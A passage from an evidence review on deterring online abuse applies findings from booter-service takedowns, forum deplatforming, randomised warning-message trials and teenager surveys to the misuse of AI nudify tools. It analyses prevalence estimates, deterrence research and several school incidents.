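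Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, combined the attack totals that booters publish about themselves with five years of records from decoy servers, which log attacks whichever service launched them. They modelled weekly attack numbers to test whether they dropped after each police action. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Takedowns of single booters were followed by significant but brief reductions, while reductions after broader measures lasted longer. When HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. After the FBI made arrests and seized 15 booter sites in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

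Britain's National Crime Agency tried a milder measure for about six months from late 2017, buying search adverts that told people in the UK who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to climb. The comparison between the two countries had no random assignment, so something else in Britain could have caused the difference. The result is still notable because the adverts blocked nothing, and it would fit Cornish and Clarke's idea of the mundane offender who needs only a reminder.

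*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied the largest campaign so far, in which police in several countries seized booter sites in two waves from December 2022 and set up fake booter sites of their own. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically within two days, but the revived sites had 80–90% less traffic under their new addresses than before. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, and the second had little effect. The overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

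The total number of attacks fell and then recovered. The decoy servers pick up attacks from any booter, so the fall cannot simply reflect customers moving to a rival. The recovery suggests that they eventually found one, or that new customers replaced them. A few weeks' disruption may stop a gamer who is angry about tonight's match, since he has probably forgotten it six weeks later, but someone who attacks websites for money just waits.

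### A harassment forum and the sex-advertising sites

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment of people. In September 2022, after a public campaign, the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting the site, and other firms withdrew service over the following months. *No Easy Way Out*, by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, tracked the forum's posts, its web traffic and related Telegram channels. The forum went down repeatedly over several weeks. Some members moved to Telegram, and traffic shifted to the forum's spare web addresses. Once the campaigners lost interest, users returned to the main site, but activity settled at about half its former level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of core members.

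That split is the best evidence in this group for the prediction that obstacles remove casual users first. It also shows the limits of obstacles, since the core members of a harassment forum do much of the harassing. The disruption also attracted newcomers, whose posts grew more toxic in their first weeks. Nothing comparable happened with gas or motorcycle helmets, which nobody treated as a cause to defend.

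The United States provides a test on a much larger market. In April 2018 Congress's FOSTA-SESTA package made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist had closed its personal adverts a few weeks earlier, and the FBI seized Backpage, the leading site for sex adverts, days before the president signed the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that the market had scattered across many platforms, some hosted abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. Prosecutors had used the new offence only once by then. Because the office did not estimate whether the market had shrunk, the case is good evidence of displacement but weak evidence about the market's total size.

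*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), a study of the closure of MrDeepfakes, also summarizes wider research on platform bans and financial pressure. Some bans reduce activity on the platform that imposes them, while others push communities to less visible places. Pressure on payment firms and advertising networks has had limited success because site owners find other sources of income, such as cryptocurrency or fringe advertisers.

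### What carries over to generative AI

The finding that applies best to AI misuse is the difference between casual and committed offenders. Motorcycle thefts fell by more than 60% under the helmet law, although any thief could have bought a helmet, and the same difference appeared at Kiwi Farms. A schoolboy with a passing idea of nudifying a classmate and no payment card is much like a youth who spots an unlocked motorcycle and has no helmet. The helmet law also worked only once police issued fines, which suggests that a rule against nudifying classmates will do little if pupils see no sign of enforcement. However, some nudify users are more like the core of Kiwi Farms, and obstacles that a determined person can prepare for will not stop them.

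Breadth seems to matter too. Removing one booter had a brief effect, while closing the forum section where many booters advertised reduced attacks for three months. The closest AI counterparts to that section are search engines, app stores and advertising networks. Revived booters also lost 80–90% of their visitors even though they were working again within days, which suggests that being easy to find matters.

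The effects of the gas change lasted because it reached every household and none could get the old gas back. Nudify operators are more like booter operators, who earn money from the service and can reopen under a new address in a day. The effects of action against nudify services are therefore more likely to last weeks than decades, unless the pressure continues. Booter attacks recovered after a single wave of seizures, and the second wave achieved less than the first.

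Substitutes for AI tools are also easier to find than substitutes in most of the classic cases. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a shop that sells alcohol to minors. When it closes, its young customers may not know which other shop would serve them, and most shops would not. An online search for a nudify tool returns several that would serve the user. The steering locks are a better comparison here than the helmets, because a thief could still find a similar car without a lock.

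Finally, researchers could measure the total number of attacks in the booter market because every attack sends internet traffic that decoy servers can record. Police can count stolen motorcycles because owners report over 90% of thefts, according to British and Dutch surveys. A fake nude that a boy makes at home and shows to three friends on his phone leaves no comparable record, and the girl in it may never find out that it exists.

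## Experiments with warning messages

A warning is one of the mildest obstacles because it doesn't block anything. It appears after someone types a search or clicks a link, and they can continue with one more click. It can only work by changing what they believe. If it states that sharing such pictures is a crime, they can no longer claim they didn't know, and they may wonder whether somebody is watching.

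In the decision rule set out earlier, a warning doesn't change the reward and adds almost no effort, so to deter someone it has to raise either guilt or the perceived chance of a sanction. The curious 14-year-old in the made-up example would stop if a warning raised his estimate of that chance from 1% to just above 2%. The man who wants revenge on his former girlfriend would have to put the chance above 28%, and a warning is unlikely to persuade him of that.

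If Cornish and Clarke are right that people have already resolved any moral doubts by the time they act, a warning about arrest should stop more people than a warning about harm to victims.

### Decoy websites

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues used a decoy, which researchers call a honeypot, because no ethics committee would let them offer people real child sexual abuse material to see who accepts. They commissioned a functioning men's fitness site called GetFit, with articles on diet and muscle building, and bought social media adverts to draw young Australian men to it. They placed fake adverts for pornography among the real ones on the site. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

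In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised a fake site called Just Barely Legal, supposedly featuring adult performers who look younger than they are, as a legal stand-in for abuse material. Between November 2017 and April 2019, 419 people clicked on the advert. A program randomly sent 100 of them straight to the site's front page and showed the other 319 one of four warnings first. Anyone who then pressed "enter" saw a notice that the site was down for maintenance, and the researchers counted the press as an attempt to access the site.

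Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter. One of the four warnings, whose wording is reproduced in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme reviews, was that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". Of the 99 people who saw it, 48% tried to enter. Another was that police may use IP addresses to track users, and about half of the 81 people who saw it tried to enter. The other two warnings, that viewers might become aroused by children and that the people shown suffer lasting distress, had less effect. Of the people who saw the less effective one, 62% still tried to enter. With only about 70 people in each of those two groups, the 11-point gap from the unwarned group could easily be chance.

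This fits Cornish and Clarke's account fairly well, since the practical threat worked better than the appeal to conscience. The unwarned visitors had no extra page to click through, so some of the warnings' effect might come from the interruption alone. But the harm messages interrupted people just as much. Unless their wording somehow encouraged people, the interruption alone can explain a gap of at most about 11 points, and the warning about arrest produced a gap of 25.

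The image-sharing trial is closer to the misuse of AI. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) used the same fitness site to advertise Swap My Babe, a fake service that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 people clicked on the advert. Almost all were probably Australian men aged 18 to 32, though the researchers recorded only IP addresses and inferred age and sex from the advertising. One of the three groups was a control and saw no warning. The other two saw a full-screen notice, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. One of these two groups also saw a nine-second cartoon of a man who uploads a picture and is then arrested.

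| Group | Clicked on the advert | Reached the front page | Pressed "enter" | Share of all who clicked on the advert | Share of those who reached the front page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% | 64% |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% | 78% |
| Text warning and cartoon | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% | 80% |

Both warnings reduced attempts by a statistically significant amount, but the five-point difference between them was not significant. Prichard and colleagues argue that the cartoon was redundant because other features of the notice had already caught people's attention.

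The last column of the table shows that people who read a warning and carried on were more likely to press "enter" than people who had never seen one. The warning had probably already turned away people who were only half interested, as the theory of small obstacles predicts, leaving a keener group. The trial did not ask about motives, so this explanation is an inference from the counts.

A company without a control group could easily overstate the effect of its own warning by counting everyone who turned back as a deterred offender. In the table, 101 of the 177 people who saw the text warning never pressed "enter". But 40% of the unwarned group also turned back, which would be about 71 people out of 177, so the warning accounts for about 30 of the 101.

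The trial measured clicks on a site's front page. Nobody uploaded a picture, and nobody knows how many would have. Prichard and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may have been curious about the pornography and left because they feared the site contained something illegal. They regard this as a benefit, because those people stayed away from a place where they might have decided to share a picture. That is reasonable, but the 17-point drop in attempts does not show that image sharing would fall by the same amount. The researchers also did not see where people went after they left.

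*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, a third trial from the same team, makes the role of fear less clear. In it, 474 men aged 18 to 30 tried to reach a supposed "barely legal" site. One group saw a threat with a picture, and two groups saw messages that encouraged them to seek help, one with a picture and one without. About three-quarters of the unwarned men tried to enter, against 35–47% of the men in the warned groups. Pictures again made no difference. The messages about seeking help deterred many men without threatening arrest. Perhaps they implied that the site was for people with a problem, or that its contents were illegal, which could put off someone who was only curious.

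CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective", its top grade, based on the "barely legal" and image-sharing trials, but for the "barely legal" trial its reviewers compared the control group with only the most successful of the four messages. The grade is fair for a warning about arrest shown to young men on a decoy site, but too generous for warnings in general.

### Warnings on Google and Pornhub

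Since November 2013, Google has shown a box above the results when someone searches for child sexual abuse material. In most countries, the older version mainly directed people to hotlines where they could report the material. In the six months before February 2025, the box appeared on about 20 million searches a month, including some by people who were only following a news story. On 12 February 2025, Google introduced a new version in eleven countries. It places more emphasis on the consequences of looking for such material and, where Google has a local partner, links to a confidential helpline.

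Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine of those countries with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google never showed a box. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without a measure from the change over the same period in places with it. The method gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed in parallel without the measure.

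The sample contained about 697,000 search sessions from the nine countries and 372,000 from the other five. Each session included at least one search for abuse material and lasted from a few minutes to a day. Umbach and colleagues checked whether the person made another such search before the session ended. The new box reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. In the European countries alone, the reduction was 5.6 points.

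About four fewer sessions in every 100 contained a second search. This difference is smaller than the 17 points in the image-sharing trial, but the trial compared a warning with no warning, while Google replaced an old warning with a new one. The old warning may have already deterred the people who were easiest to deter, leaving the new one to deter only the rest.

Nobody has measured the effect of Google's old warning box by itself. Google reported in 2018 that searches for child sexual abuse material had fallen thirteenfold since it introduced warnings, according to *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026), a report from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity. But Google also keeps such material out of its search results and suggestions, and the figure does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of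 these other measures.

The 3.8-point estimate also has weaknesses. Google deletes detailed logs after 90 days, so the researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change to test whether the two groups of countries had been moving in parallel. They also tried comparing languages within the same country, such as English and Spanish in the United States, because Google had changed the box in only one of them. They dropped that analysis because the trends had not been parallel. After Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse material in March 2025, many Danes apparently searched once out of curiosity. These single searches made repeat searching look rarer in the comparison countries, which probably hid part of the effect. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Google, and outsiders cannot check the logs.

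The most important gap for the question of total misuse is that the logs cover only Google. As Umbach and colleagues point out, a person who gives up looks the same in the logs as one who closes Google and opens the Tor browser, which gives access to the dark web. Some of the four in a hundred may have gone to another search engine. The data also do not show whether someone who stopped searched again a few days later.

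In a second large case, Pornhub began showing British users a warning page in February 2021 when they searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that offered the number of Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. The most quoted result in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) is that almost 82% of the 2.18 million sessions with a warning contained only one, meaning the user did not make another such search in that session. Around 5,600 sessions contained many warnings.

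The 82% figure has no comparison group. Some people would have searched once and stopped anyway, just as 40% of the unwarned men turned back from Swap My Babe. Some of the search terms were also ambiguous. "Young teen" triggered the warning nearly 68,000 times, and some of those users presumably wanted legal videos of adults.

A "session" on Pornhub lasts as long as a cookie, a small file in the user's browser, which can remain there for weeks or months. A single warning in a session that long is a stronger result than it may seem, because the person did not repeat the search in all that time. But a private browsing window creates a new cookie at each visit, so a man who uses one to make such a search every night appears in the data as a series of people who each stopped after one warning. Scanlan and colleagues could not tell how often this happened.

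Their evidence for the chatbot is somewhat better, because its operators switched it off for four weeks in the summer of 2023. The table shows the share of all British Pornhub searches that triggered a warning in July of three successive years.

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning page | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning page and chatbot | 0.080% |
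| July 2023 | Warning page, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share was lowest while the chatbot was running, and all three differences were statistically significant. But the share was much lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, although users saw no chatbot in either month. Something other than the chatbot therefore lowered it, perhaps the warning page, a change in Pornhub's audience, or both. Pornhub had also reworded the warning in May and June 2023. The data begin after the warning page was introduced, so they don't measure how many searches it prevented.

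In 37% of the warned sessions, the user's first action was a search that triggered the warning, so these users had probably come intending to make that search. They stayed on the site after the warning and watched about as many videos as other warned users, all of them legal pornography. If these videos replaced abuse material, the displacement was harmless. Scanlan and colleagues do not know whether some of these users also went to other sites or the dark web.

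### Clicks on the help link, and fading attention

Most of the large studies also count how many people click through to a helpline or self-help page. The rates differ enormously.

| Service | Notice | Clicks through to help |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, UK | Chatbot on the warning page | 490 in about 2.8 million displays (0.02%) |
| Google Search, nine countries | New box | 0.73% of sessions |
| Mega, a cloud storage company | Warning when a user opens a link to removed abuse material | 1–2% of displays |
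| Ahmia, a dark-web search engine | Several messages under test | 15.67% |

Clicking a help link does not mean a person has given up, and people can also give up without clicking. But clicks show whether people read the notice and which wording they respond to. In Britain, the old Google box already had a helpline link below a prompt to report. When the new box put help first, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

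The Ahmia experiment is the largest test of warning wording. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) varied the message over 140 days, during which more than 3 million searches triggered a warning. Every active message drew more clicks than a neutral one, and a message about harm drew the most. Before the campaign, the site-wide click rate was 8.73%.

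Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024), a summary of research it funded, describes University of Kent studies in which participants rated sample messages. They thought messages about illegality or harm would be best at stopping further searches but weaker at getting people to seek help. On Ahmia, however, the message about harm was the best at getting people to seek help. The two audiences differ a great deal, but the mismatch is a reason to base warnings on what people do rather than what they predict.

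People also seem to get used to warnings. On Pornhub, requests for information about the helpline fell faster than the searches that triggered the chatbot. On Mega, the share of users who clicked fell after the launch in May 2024. Smith and colleagues suspect habituation in both cases, but it may also be that the people most open to help clicked early, leaving the less willing behind. A new version can win back some attention: when Microsoft's search engine Bing moved and reworded its warning, its click-through rate in Britain rose by 47%. These findings don't show whether the deterrent effect fades along with the clicks. It probably would if it depends on perceived risk, because people who have repeatedly ignored the same notice and never heard from the police have reason to think the risk is low.

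Smith and colleagues also count each of the 70 million warnings that their partners showed in 2024 and 2025 as an intercepted attempt. The image-sharing trial suggests that far fewer attempts were intercepted, because its text warning changed the behaviour of about 30 of 177 people, or one in six. The proportion may be quite different among people who search for real abuse material, but it is very unlikely to be 100%.

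### Intimate images and AI tools

All of this evidence concerns child sexual abuse material, or legal material used as a stand-in for it. There is much less evidence on fake nudes of classmates, colleagues and former partners. Rao and Thakur (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Search*, examine messages that a search engine or social network could show to people who look for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. They call such searches under-studied and focus on how to design the messages. Center for Democracy & Technology's *November U.S. Newsletter* (2025) describes the report as the product of a working group of technology companies, survivors' organisations and digital rights experts, and presents the approach as already successful with other kinds of content. The case for using it here therefore rests on studies like those above.

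Pornhub already shows deterrent messages on some searches for non-consensual intimate images, but the chatbot evaluation covered only search terms linked to child abuse. Smith and colleagues list AI among the sectors where warnings are running or in development. They plan randomised comparisons of different messages about child abuse material in the adult and AI sectors before their project ends in June 2027. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a warning inside an AI image tool, or on a search for a nudify service, changes what people do.

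Swap My Babe is the closest thing to a test of warnings about nudify tools, since it invited young men to upload a picture of a woman they knew. Its 17-point drop is a reason for optimism about casual users, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller effect with nudify tools.

Almost everyone knows that child abuse material is a crime, so a warning reminds people of a legal threat they already believe in. Laws on fake nudes of adults are newer and vary by place, which makes the threat vaguer and easier to dismiss. The law is much clearer for fake nudes of minors, but the trials recruited adults, and teenagers may not respond the same way. Pornhub's users also had a huge catalogue of legal videos to turn to, whereas a boy who wants a fake nude of a particular girl has no legal substitute.

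The third problem is that someone has to be willing to show the warning. The researchers owned the fitness site in the trials, and Google and Pornhub chose to show their notices. The operators of nudify sites want customers, so the warning would have to appear before people reach those sites, in a search engine, an app store or a social network, or inside a general image tool whose developer wants to prevent misuse. A person who has bookmarked a nudify site, or who follows a friend's link in a group chat, would not see it.

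Suppose that 40% of nudify users arrive through search engines, that a warning there stops 28% of them (the relative drop from 60% to 43% in the image-sharing trial), and that half of those stopped find another route. Only the 28% comes from data, and the other two figures are assumptions. Total use would fall by 0.4 × 0.28 × 0.5, or about 6%. If nobody found another route, it would fall by 11%.

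A search engine could also rank the tools lower in its results. *It's the Algorithm* describes a field experiment with a web search engine on nearly half a million results pages that contained links to misinformation sites. Ranking those links lower cut engagement with the sites by more than half, while informative notices had no statistically significant effect. A warning about fake nudes might work better than those notices because it could mention the risk of arrest, whereas reading misinformation is legal. Even so, ranking links lower does not require persuading beginners who never see them.

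Umbach and colleagues urge companies to test their warnings with randomised trials, and searches for nudify tools would suit such a trial. A search engine could show a warning to a random half of the people who type "undress app" and compare how many in each half click through to a tool. This would show whether the warning reduces clicks from the results page. Researchers would need records of people's wider browsing, like the panel data used in the study of age-verification laws, to find out whether those the warning stopped reached a tool another way that week.

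## Can teenagers be deterred? Surveys and studies of young offenders

The warning trials recruited adults, but the pupils who make fake nudes of classmates are mostly 13 to 17. Estimates of how many pupils do this vary enormously between surveys.

Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, has twice asked teenagers, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" It reported the results in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). For *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, asked more broadly about "AI-generated nudes or sexual content" of any kind. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, asked about nudify tools and included pictures that teenagers make of themselves.

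| Survey | US teenagers aged 13–17 | What they had made | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 724 | Deepfake nudes of someone else | 1% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 | Deepfake nudes of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | 1,314 | AI sexual content of any subject | 8% |
| Steel, January 2025 | 557 | A nudified picture of themselves | 55% |

Thorn's 2% comes from about 13 teenagers. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 1% to 3%, so the rise from 1% is not evidence of a trend. At 2%, a school of 1,000 pupils would have 20 such pupils.

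The 8% that Common Sense Media found includes teenagers who made pictures of celebrities, cartoon characters or themselves. Among the 231 respondents who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. If that share holds for the makers alone, about 5% of teenagers have made such content of themselves or people they know, and fewer have made it of someone else they know.

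Steel's 55% is hard to believe as a national figure. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part. Of the 936 people who started the survey, 264 gave an age outside the 13 to 17 range it was meant for. Steel excluded them, but having so many raises doubts about who else was answering. In the same sample, 36% said someone had made such an image of them without consent, about nine times the share in Thorn's latest survey.

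These estimates could be too low or too high. Thorn warns that shame probably leads to under-reporting, and it recruited minors through their parents, which may have kept some away or made them cautious. But online panels also attract people who click carelessly or for fun. When the Pew Research Center asked members of such a panel in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of the adults under 30 said yes. Thorn used attention checks and daily manual reviews to remove such answers, but if the true rate is 2%, a dozen false answers that got through would be enough to double the measured rate.

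Teenagers are also more likely to say that their friends have done this than to admit doing it themselves. In Thorn's 2023 survey, 11% of minors thought friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. This gap can arise without under-reporting. If 2% of teenagers have done it and a pupil has six friends, the chance that at least one has done it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

Surveys of victims give a rough cross-check. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Some 6.4% said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent, and 26% of those said AI was involved, or about 1.7% of all respondents. The real figure is probably higher, because the survey counted "I don't know" as no and victims who never find out can't report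 anything. Among victims of either type of online sexual abuse covered (image sharing and approaches by adults), 27% of boys but only 9% of girls said AI was involved. Thorn also found that more boys than girls said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them (5% against 2%). These differences are puzzling because many nudify tools work only on female bodies. Boys may be encountering AI in blackmail by strangers, girls may be less likely to find out, or boys may answer such questions less seriously.

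England has less data on young people who make deepfakes. *One day this could happen to me*, a 2025 report by the Children's Commissioner, who represents children's interests, relied on focus groups in schools and has no figure for how many young people make them. NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) summarises a police-commissioned poll of 1,700 members of the general public. About 5% had made a deepfake of some kind, and 34% of those had made a sexual one of someone they knew, or roughly 29 people (1.7% of those polled).

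In surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US digital rights group, 15% of high school students and 11% of teachers had heard of deepfake intimate images being shared at their school in the 2023–24 school year. Hundreds of pupils can hear about a single incident, so the student figure reflects how many schools have had a case that people talked about. It is little help in estimating how many pupils were responsible.

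### How they found the tools, and what they thought they were doing

Thorn's 2024 survey found only 24 people aged 13 to 20 who admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Each person accounts for about four percentage points in the results for this group, so those results are preliminary.

Seventy-one per cent had learned of the tool on social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link someone sent them. Seventy per cent had downloaded an app from their phone's app store. Hardly any of this required looking in obscure places. The Children's Commissioner also names search engines and social media as the most common routes to nudify tools in Britain.

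Their motives differed. A 14-year-old boy wanted "to get revenge on them for bullying me". An 18-year-old woman did it because someone dared her, and a 15-year-old boy was curious what it would look like. Another 18-year-old said he was aroused and not thinking straight. Most of them fit Cornish and Clarke's mundane offender, whom a small obstacle might stop, but the boy who wanted revenge may not. In Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, the sex researcher Debby Herbenick, who advised the organization, offers a less innocent reading. Boys were nearly three times as likely as girls to have made AI sexual content (11% against 4%), which she says matches data on sexual harassment in schools. If harassment is the main motive, the boys have a particular girl in mind and would still want to harass her if an app were blocked.

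About two-thirds of the 24 had shown the image to someone. Thirty per cent had shown it to people at their school and 26% to the person in it, while 27% had kept it to themselves. The sharing at school suggests that, for at least some of them, showing the image to others is part of the reward.

Most teenagers say they know that making deepfake nudes is wrong. In the same Thorn survey, 84% of the 1,200 respondents said deepfake nudes harm the person shown, and 9% said they don't. Among those who saw no harm, the most common reason, given by 28%, was that the picture is fake. When asked whether someone under 18 may legally make a deepfake nude of another minor, 80% said no and 19% said yes, as did 21% of boys aged 13 to 17. US federal law bans sexual images of minors even if they are made with AI. Common Sense Media found that 23% of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content thought it less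 harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

So a lesson on the law would teach something new to about one boy in five. The rest already believe what a lesson or poster would tell them, so if they go ahead, ignorance can't be the reason. Thorn doesn't report what the 24 makers themselves believed about the law, which would have been more useful, though with so small a group it might not have settled much.

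### Likely punishment and heavy punishment

A teenager who knows the law may still not expect to be punished for breaking it. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Much of the evidence comes from policing. Crime falls where police are visibly present, while adding years to already long sentences does little to deter it.

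Florida arrest records allow a nearly direct test of whether harsher punishment deters young people. A person arrested there just after turning 18 faces the adult courts and much longer expected confinement than one arrested just before. David Lee and Justin McCrary compared arrests on either side of that birthday and found that the odds of offending dropped by only about 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Steven Levitt's 1998 study of state-level data reached a different conclusion, finding that crime fell more sharply at the age of majority in states where adult courts were harsh compared with juvenile courts. The Florida data are more convincing on whether teenagers respond to the change because they follow individuals by exact age. Neither study concerns sexual images, and most of the young people in them had already offended.

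The chance of being caught for making fake nudes seems low. Of the 45 teenage victims in Thorn's 2024 sample, 34% reported the person to their school and 30% to the police. If victims find out only when the maker shows them the picture, which 26% of makers did, roughly 9% of makers (0.26 × 0.34) would face a report from the victim to the school. If victims find out whenever the maker shows the picture to anybody, the figure rises to 22%. Reports from friends and parents would raise these estimates, but the school would still have to find the picture and prove who made it. The samples are also tiny. For adults in Britain, the chance looks even smaller, since only 4% of people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline also went to the police, according to the NPCC.

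Punishment can also change what a young person expects next time. Researchers in the Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 serious young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years and repeatedly asked them how likely they thought they were to get caught. Using these answers, Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran (2011) found that someone who committed one crime and was arrested raised his estimate by about 6% compared with what it would have been without the arrest. Experienced offenders changed their estimates less than beginners did, presumably because one arrest is a small part of a long record.

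For somebody who expects a 10% chance of getting caught, a 6% rise brings the estimate to only 10.6%, a small effect for an arrest. But the finding about beginners is encouraging for schools, where most makers of fake nudes have no record. It also implies that a boy who makes ten pictures and hears nothing will learn that the risk is low. Loughran and colleagues (2009) studied the same young people and found that placing them in an institution instead of on probation didn't reduce later arrests overall, and that longer stays brought little or no benefit.

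### Trials of frightening and prosecuting teenagers

"Scared Straight" programmes take teenagers into prisons, where inmates describe life inside, often aggressively, to frighten them out of crime. In a review updated in 2013, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues gathered nine trials that had assigned 946 young people, nearly all male, to a visit or no visit, at random or by a similar method. In the seven trials that could be combined, the visits raised the odds of a later offence by roughly two-thirds. Teenagers may have admired the inmates or taken the visit as a challenge, but the trials were not designed to find out why.

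Petrosino, Carolyn Turpin-Petrosino and Sarah Guckenburg (2010) reviewed 29 experiments, with about 7,300 juveniles, that compared formal processing in the juvenile courts with diversion, which meant either release with no further action or referral to a service such as counselling. Formal processing did not reduce later offending and, on average, slightly increased it. The difference was larger when diverted teenagers received a service than when they were simply released.

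Both reviews cover what happens to teenagers after they come into contact with the justice system. They don't measure whether a law deters the hundreds of pupils who were never caught, which is the effect legislators usually want from a criminal offence. A prosecution could make the convicted boy's behaviour slightly worse and still deter the rest of his year group. Evidence of that deterrence would have to come from other studies, and the Florida result is not promising.

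The opposite approach, small penalties that follow quickly and almost every time, had a famous early success. Hawaii's HOPE programme gave probationers a few days in jail immediately after every failed drug test or missed appointment, and in its first randomised trial they were 55% less likely than ordinary probationers to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial with about 1,500 probationers at four sites elsewhere in the United States found little difference in re-arrests. The participants were adults with drug problems, who are very different from schoolboys, but the failure to repeat the result is still a reason not to assume that swift and certain penalties work by themselves.

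### Impulse and an audience

Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2009) offered 935 people aged 10 to 30 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Younger adolescents were more willing than older people to take the smaller sum. In an experiment by Margo Gardner and Steinberg (2005), 306 people played a driving game in which they could gain points by driving on after a traffic light turned yellow, at the risk of a crash. Some played alone and some with two friends of the same age. People took more risks when they played with friends, and the effect was much stronger for adolescents than for adults.

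These are laboratory tasks with small stakes, but they bear on threats. A court case that might come in a year weighs little with a 14-year-old, while his friends react at once. In the earlier made-up example, a login and card payment added 3 units of friction, enough to stop the curious 14-year-old, whose margin was 2. If three friends are watching and their laughter adds 5 units to the reward, his margin rises to 7 and the same payment page no longer stops him. His friends may also remove the barrier, since only one of them needs an account.

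Friction should therefore work best on a boy alone in his bedroom, where no guardian can see him. The surveys suggest that peers are often present in other settings. Among teenagers who had shared AI sexual content or knew someone who had, 37% said people had shared it during conversations at school, and 48% named private group chats. Younger teenagers who had seen such content were more likely than older ones to have got it from a friend or acquaintance (43% of those aged 13 to 14, compared with 29% of older teenagers).

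Some teenagers think such images are easy to make. In the Common Sense Media study, a 17-year-old boy described making them as having "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over", and a 16-year-old assumed that the tools, unlike other websites, don't ask users to verify who they are. But teenagers easily get past the usual age checks. In Thorn's latest survey, 47% of minors had used an app or website before they were old enough. Of those, 63% had given a false birthday or lied about their age, 19% had had help from a parent, an older friend or a sibling, 8% had used a VPN or something similar, and 4% had used another person's photo ID. The last two figures may be low only because few services asked for more than a birthday. Asking for a date of birth adds almost no friction, and the survey doesn't show how teenagers would cope with a stricter check.

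### What happened in three schools

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify app on social media photos of more than 30 girls. According to Common Sense Media, the school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls said they had to keep attending classes with the boys who made the pictures.

The Lancaster case, in which two boys made about 350 fakes, began with an anonymous tip to a state safety line in November 2023. The private school's leaders did not alert the police, who learned of the images only in mid-2024. Prosecutors charged the boys that December, and the court put them on probation in 2026. Any lesson the boys took from the sentence came more than two years after the first report. For months, anyone at the school who knew of the tip could see that nothing had happened.

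In 2025, girls at a Louisiana middle school told staff that fake nudes were circulating on Snapchat, where messages vanish after viewing, but the adults couldn't find any. One victim, a 13-year-old girl, attacked a boy on the school bus whom she suspected, and the school expelled her before anyone else faced a serious consequence. The sheriff's office later charged two boys under a new state law.

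The boys in these cases may well have known they were breaking the law. If they resembled the boys in Thorn's survey, three in four would have said it was illegal. But the law was less clear at the time. Federal law already covered such images of minors, but New Jersey and Pennsylvania did not pass statutes on AI-made nudes until after 2023. None of the three schools gave pupils a reason to expect that the makers would be found quickly. A district in Beverly Hills, California, did better in early 2024, when it expelled five eighth-graders within weeks of discovering fake nudes of 16 classmates. Nobody has published figures on whether fewer pupils there made such pictures afterwards, so the case shows only that a school can act fast when it has the evidence.

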